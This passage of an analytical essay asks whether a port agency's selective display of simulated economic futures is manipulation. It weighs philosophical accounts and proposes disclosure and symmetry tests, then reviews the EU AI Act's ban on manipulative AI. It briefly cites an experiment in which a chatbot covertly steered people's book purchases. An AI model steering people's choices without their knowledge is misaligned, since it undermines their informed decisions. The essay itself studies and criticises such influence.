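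| Bypassing reason | Probably not | No | Probably | No |
| Trickery | Yes, if the agency thinks busts matter | Yes, if it expects readers to ignore the note | Yes, if it wants stronger feelings than it thinks the facts justify | Only if it wants readers to misjudge the odds |
| Sunstein | Yes | To a lesser degree | Depends on how much room the story leaves for thought | Hardly |
| Paltering | Yes | Yes, if it expects readers to ignore the note | Not if the story makes clear that it is one possible run | Only if it wants readers to misjudge the odds |

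The first display is wrong under most of the accounts. The exception is the account based on bypassing reason, because a resident who sees ten booms and concludes that plan A is safe may be reasoning well from bad evidence. She would think plan A leads by 31 points on average income (140 against 109), when the true lead is 16. This account seems incomplete because it can't easily explain what is wrong with the leaflet.

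They differ on the second display. The agency disclosed its selection rule in a note, but Enke's participants also knew exactly how the computer chose their numbers, and many still judged as if nothing were missing. The note clears the agency if "hidden" refers to the rule, but if it refers to the effect on readers, the influence is still hidden from many of them. The note would give residents the number they need if it read, "300 of our 1,000 runs ended in a bust, and we have left them out."

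In the third display, chance picks the run, so the agency hasn't slanted the evidence, but the story may make one future feel much more certain than it is. Vivid stories can also give people reasons, though. In the satellite experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, about a third of the comments on what had worked described discovering how much daily life depends on satellites. Someone who learns that she couldn't pay for food during an outage has learned a reason to care about satellite security. Their analysis also suggests that the stories changed attitudes mainly by making the issue feel relevant and that immersion in the story added little, but they didn't vary these feelings separately to test this.

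The last display looks the fairest, and it gets the comparison between the plans nearly right. A resident who gives each run equal weight would put plan A 15 points ahead on average income, 7.5 behind for the poorest tenth and 15 behind on employment. The true figures are 16, 8 and 16. But she would also think that plan A has a 50% chance of a bust, when the true chance is 30%. If she is willing to accept a risk of up to 40%, she will reject a plan that she would otherwise have accepted. An agency that wanted plan B could choose this layout to get that result, and almost nobody would accuse it of bias.

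None of these accounts deals well with accidents. The engineer who left the poorest tenth off a crowded chart hid nothing on purpose and tricked nobody. Michael Klenk, another philosopher, has proposed that manipulation is careless influence, in which the influencer wants an effect and doesn't care whether the influence helps people see their reasons. His account would cover an agency that prints whichever leaflet wins the most votes in tests, even if it never asks why the leaflet works. But it wouldn't cover the engineer if she was only trying to make the chart readable, even though residents lose the same information whether or not she meant to hide it.

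### Questions to ask about a preview

An agency has to decide which simulated futures to publish before philosophers agree on what counts as manipulation. It can start by asking whether people would still accept a display's influence if they knew how its contents were chosen. For example, it could tell a sample of residents, "We looked at 1,000 runs of plan A and printed ten that went well," and ask whether they would want their neighbours to vote on that basis. That display would almost certainly fail the test.

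The sample should include only people who have not seen the leaflet, because people it has persuaded may approve of it for that reason. In the book-shopping experiment, most people who had kept the book they chose still wanted it after learning that a chatbot had been steering them.

The agency also shouldn't treat an influence as acceptable just because it survives disclosure. Participants who used the As-If Machine knew the general scenario beforehand, and their attitudes still moved. They may have thought the exercise was a fair way to learn about the issue, or knowing the scenario may have made no difference. The effects held even among people with unfavourable views of AI. Warnings about chatbots have worked in some experiments and failed in others, so the agency needs to ask people whether they accept the influence as well as measure whether it persists.

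Some residents won't be able to judge a selection rule, especially one that involves statistics. In his discussion of ideal advisers, Shemmer argues that advice respects a person's autonomy only if she, or someone she reasonably trusts, could in principle see the justification for it. Otherwise, the advice is an imposition. So a dockworker who can't follow the agency's method could rely on her union's economist, provided the agency gives the economist enough detail to check it.

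Another question is whether the agency would allow a display that favoured the other side in the same way. If it prints only booms for plan A, the union should be free to print only busts. If the agency would object to the union's leaflet, it has no good defence of its own. If it wouldn't object, and both leaflets reach every household with their rules disclosed, residents have two pieces of advocacy, which is normal in a campaign. So the second display might be acceptable from the merchants' association, but not from an official body that residents expect to be impartial.

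This test doesn't catch rules that look symmetrical but favour one side. For example, showing the best run of each plan makes the riskier plan look better by comparison.

The agency should also ask whether residents can see other futures. A website could let anyone draw another run at random, look at the worst runs or change the assumption about world trade. This would weaken the first display, which works only if residents never see a bust. It would improve the third, since a reader who had just experienced a simulated boom could then choose a bust. Many people won't use the website, but a journalist or union member who does can tell others what they find, as long as the agency includes the runs it would rather not print.

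The fourth display does well on all of these questions, and the agency could fix its main fault by printing the odds next to each run. The display would still move votes, but some residents ought to change their minds when they learn how risky plan A is.

### What European law prohibits

The European Union has tried to put the line into law. Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits an AI system if all of these conditions hold:

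- The system uses subliminal techniques, which people can't consciously notice, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

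The European Commission published guidelines on the prohibitions in the same month. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. In the Commission's reading, the article bans a system only if it meets every condition. The Commission counts physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and it excludes from the ban lawful persuasion that is transparent and respects people's autonomy.

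An accurate but selective preview might meet the first condition. The guidelines cover misleading information as well as false information, which could include paltering. But the article is about techniques that an AI system uses. If the simulator produced 2,000 honest runs and an official then chose ten that showed booms for a printed leaflet, the agency could argue that the official, not the AI system, had deceived people. That argument would be weaker if the system selected the runs or wrote a personal story for each resident.

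The second and third conditions require evidence about what people would otherwise have done. A randomised test of several leaflets could provide that evidence for residents as a group. Without such a test, the agency could reply that people voted for plan A because they wanted a richer region.

Harm is probably the hardest condition to meet. A bust would leave many people poorer and out of work, which could well count as significant economic harm. But plan A raises average income across all the runs, and the agency would argue that residents who chose it made a reasonable bet. If the plan succeeded, there might be no harm of the listed kinds, even if the leaflet had decided the referendum, because the article doesn't count a distorted vote as a harm in itself.

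The Act also classes AI systems as high-risk if their makers intend them to influence the outcome of a referendum or how people vote. Such systems are allowed but must meet requirements such as documentation and human oversight. An agency could say it intended only to inform people. The category also excludes systems whose output voters don't see directly.

EU consumer law is stricter about accurate information that misleads. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a company can break the law if its overall presentation is likely to deceive average consumers and affect what they buy, even when every fact is correct. Regulators don't have to show significant harm. A careers service that sold training courses by simulating only the graduates who found good jobs could fall under this rule. The port agency's leaflet would not, because the directive covers businesses dealing with consumers,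 not public bodies informing voters.
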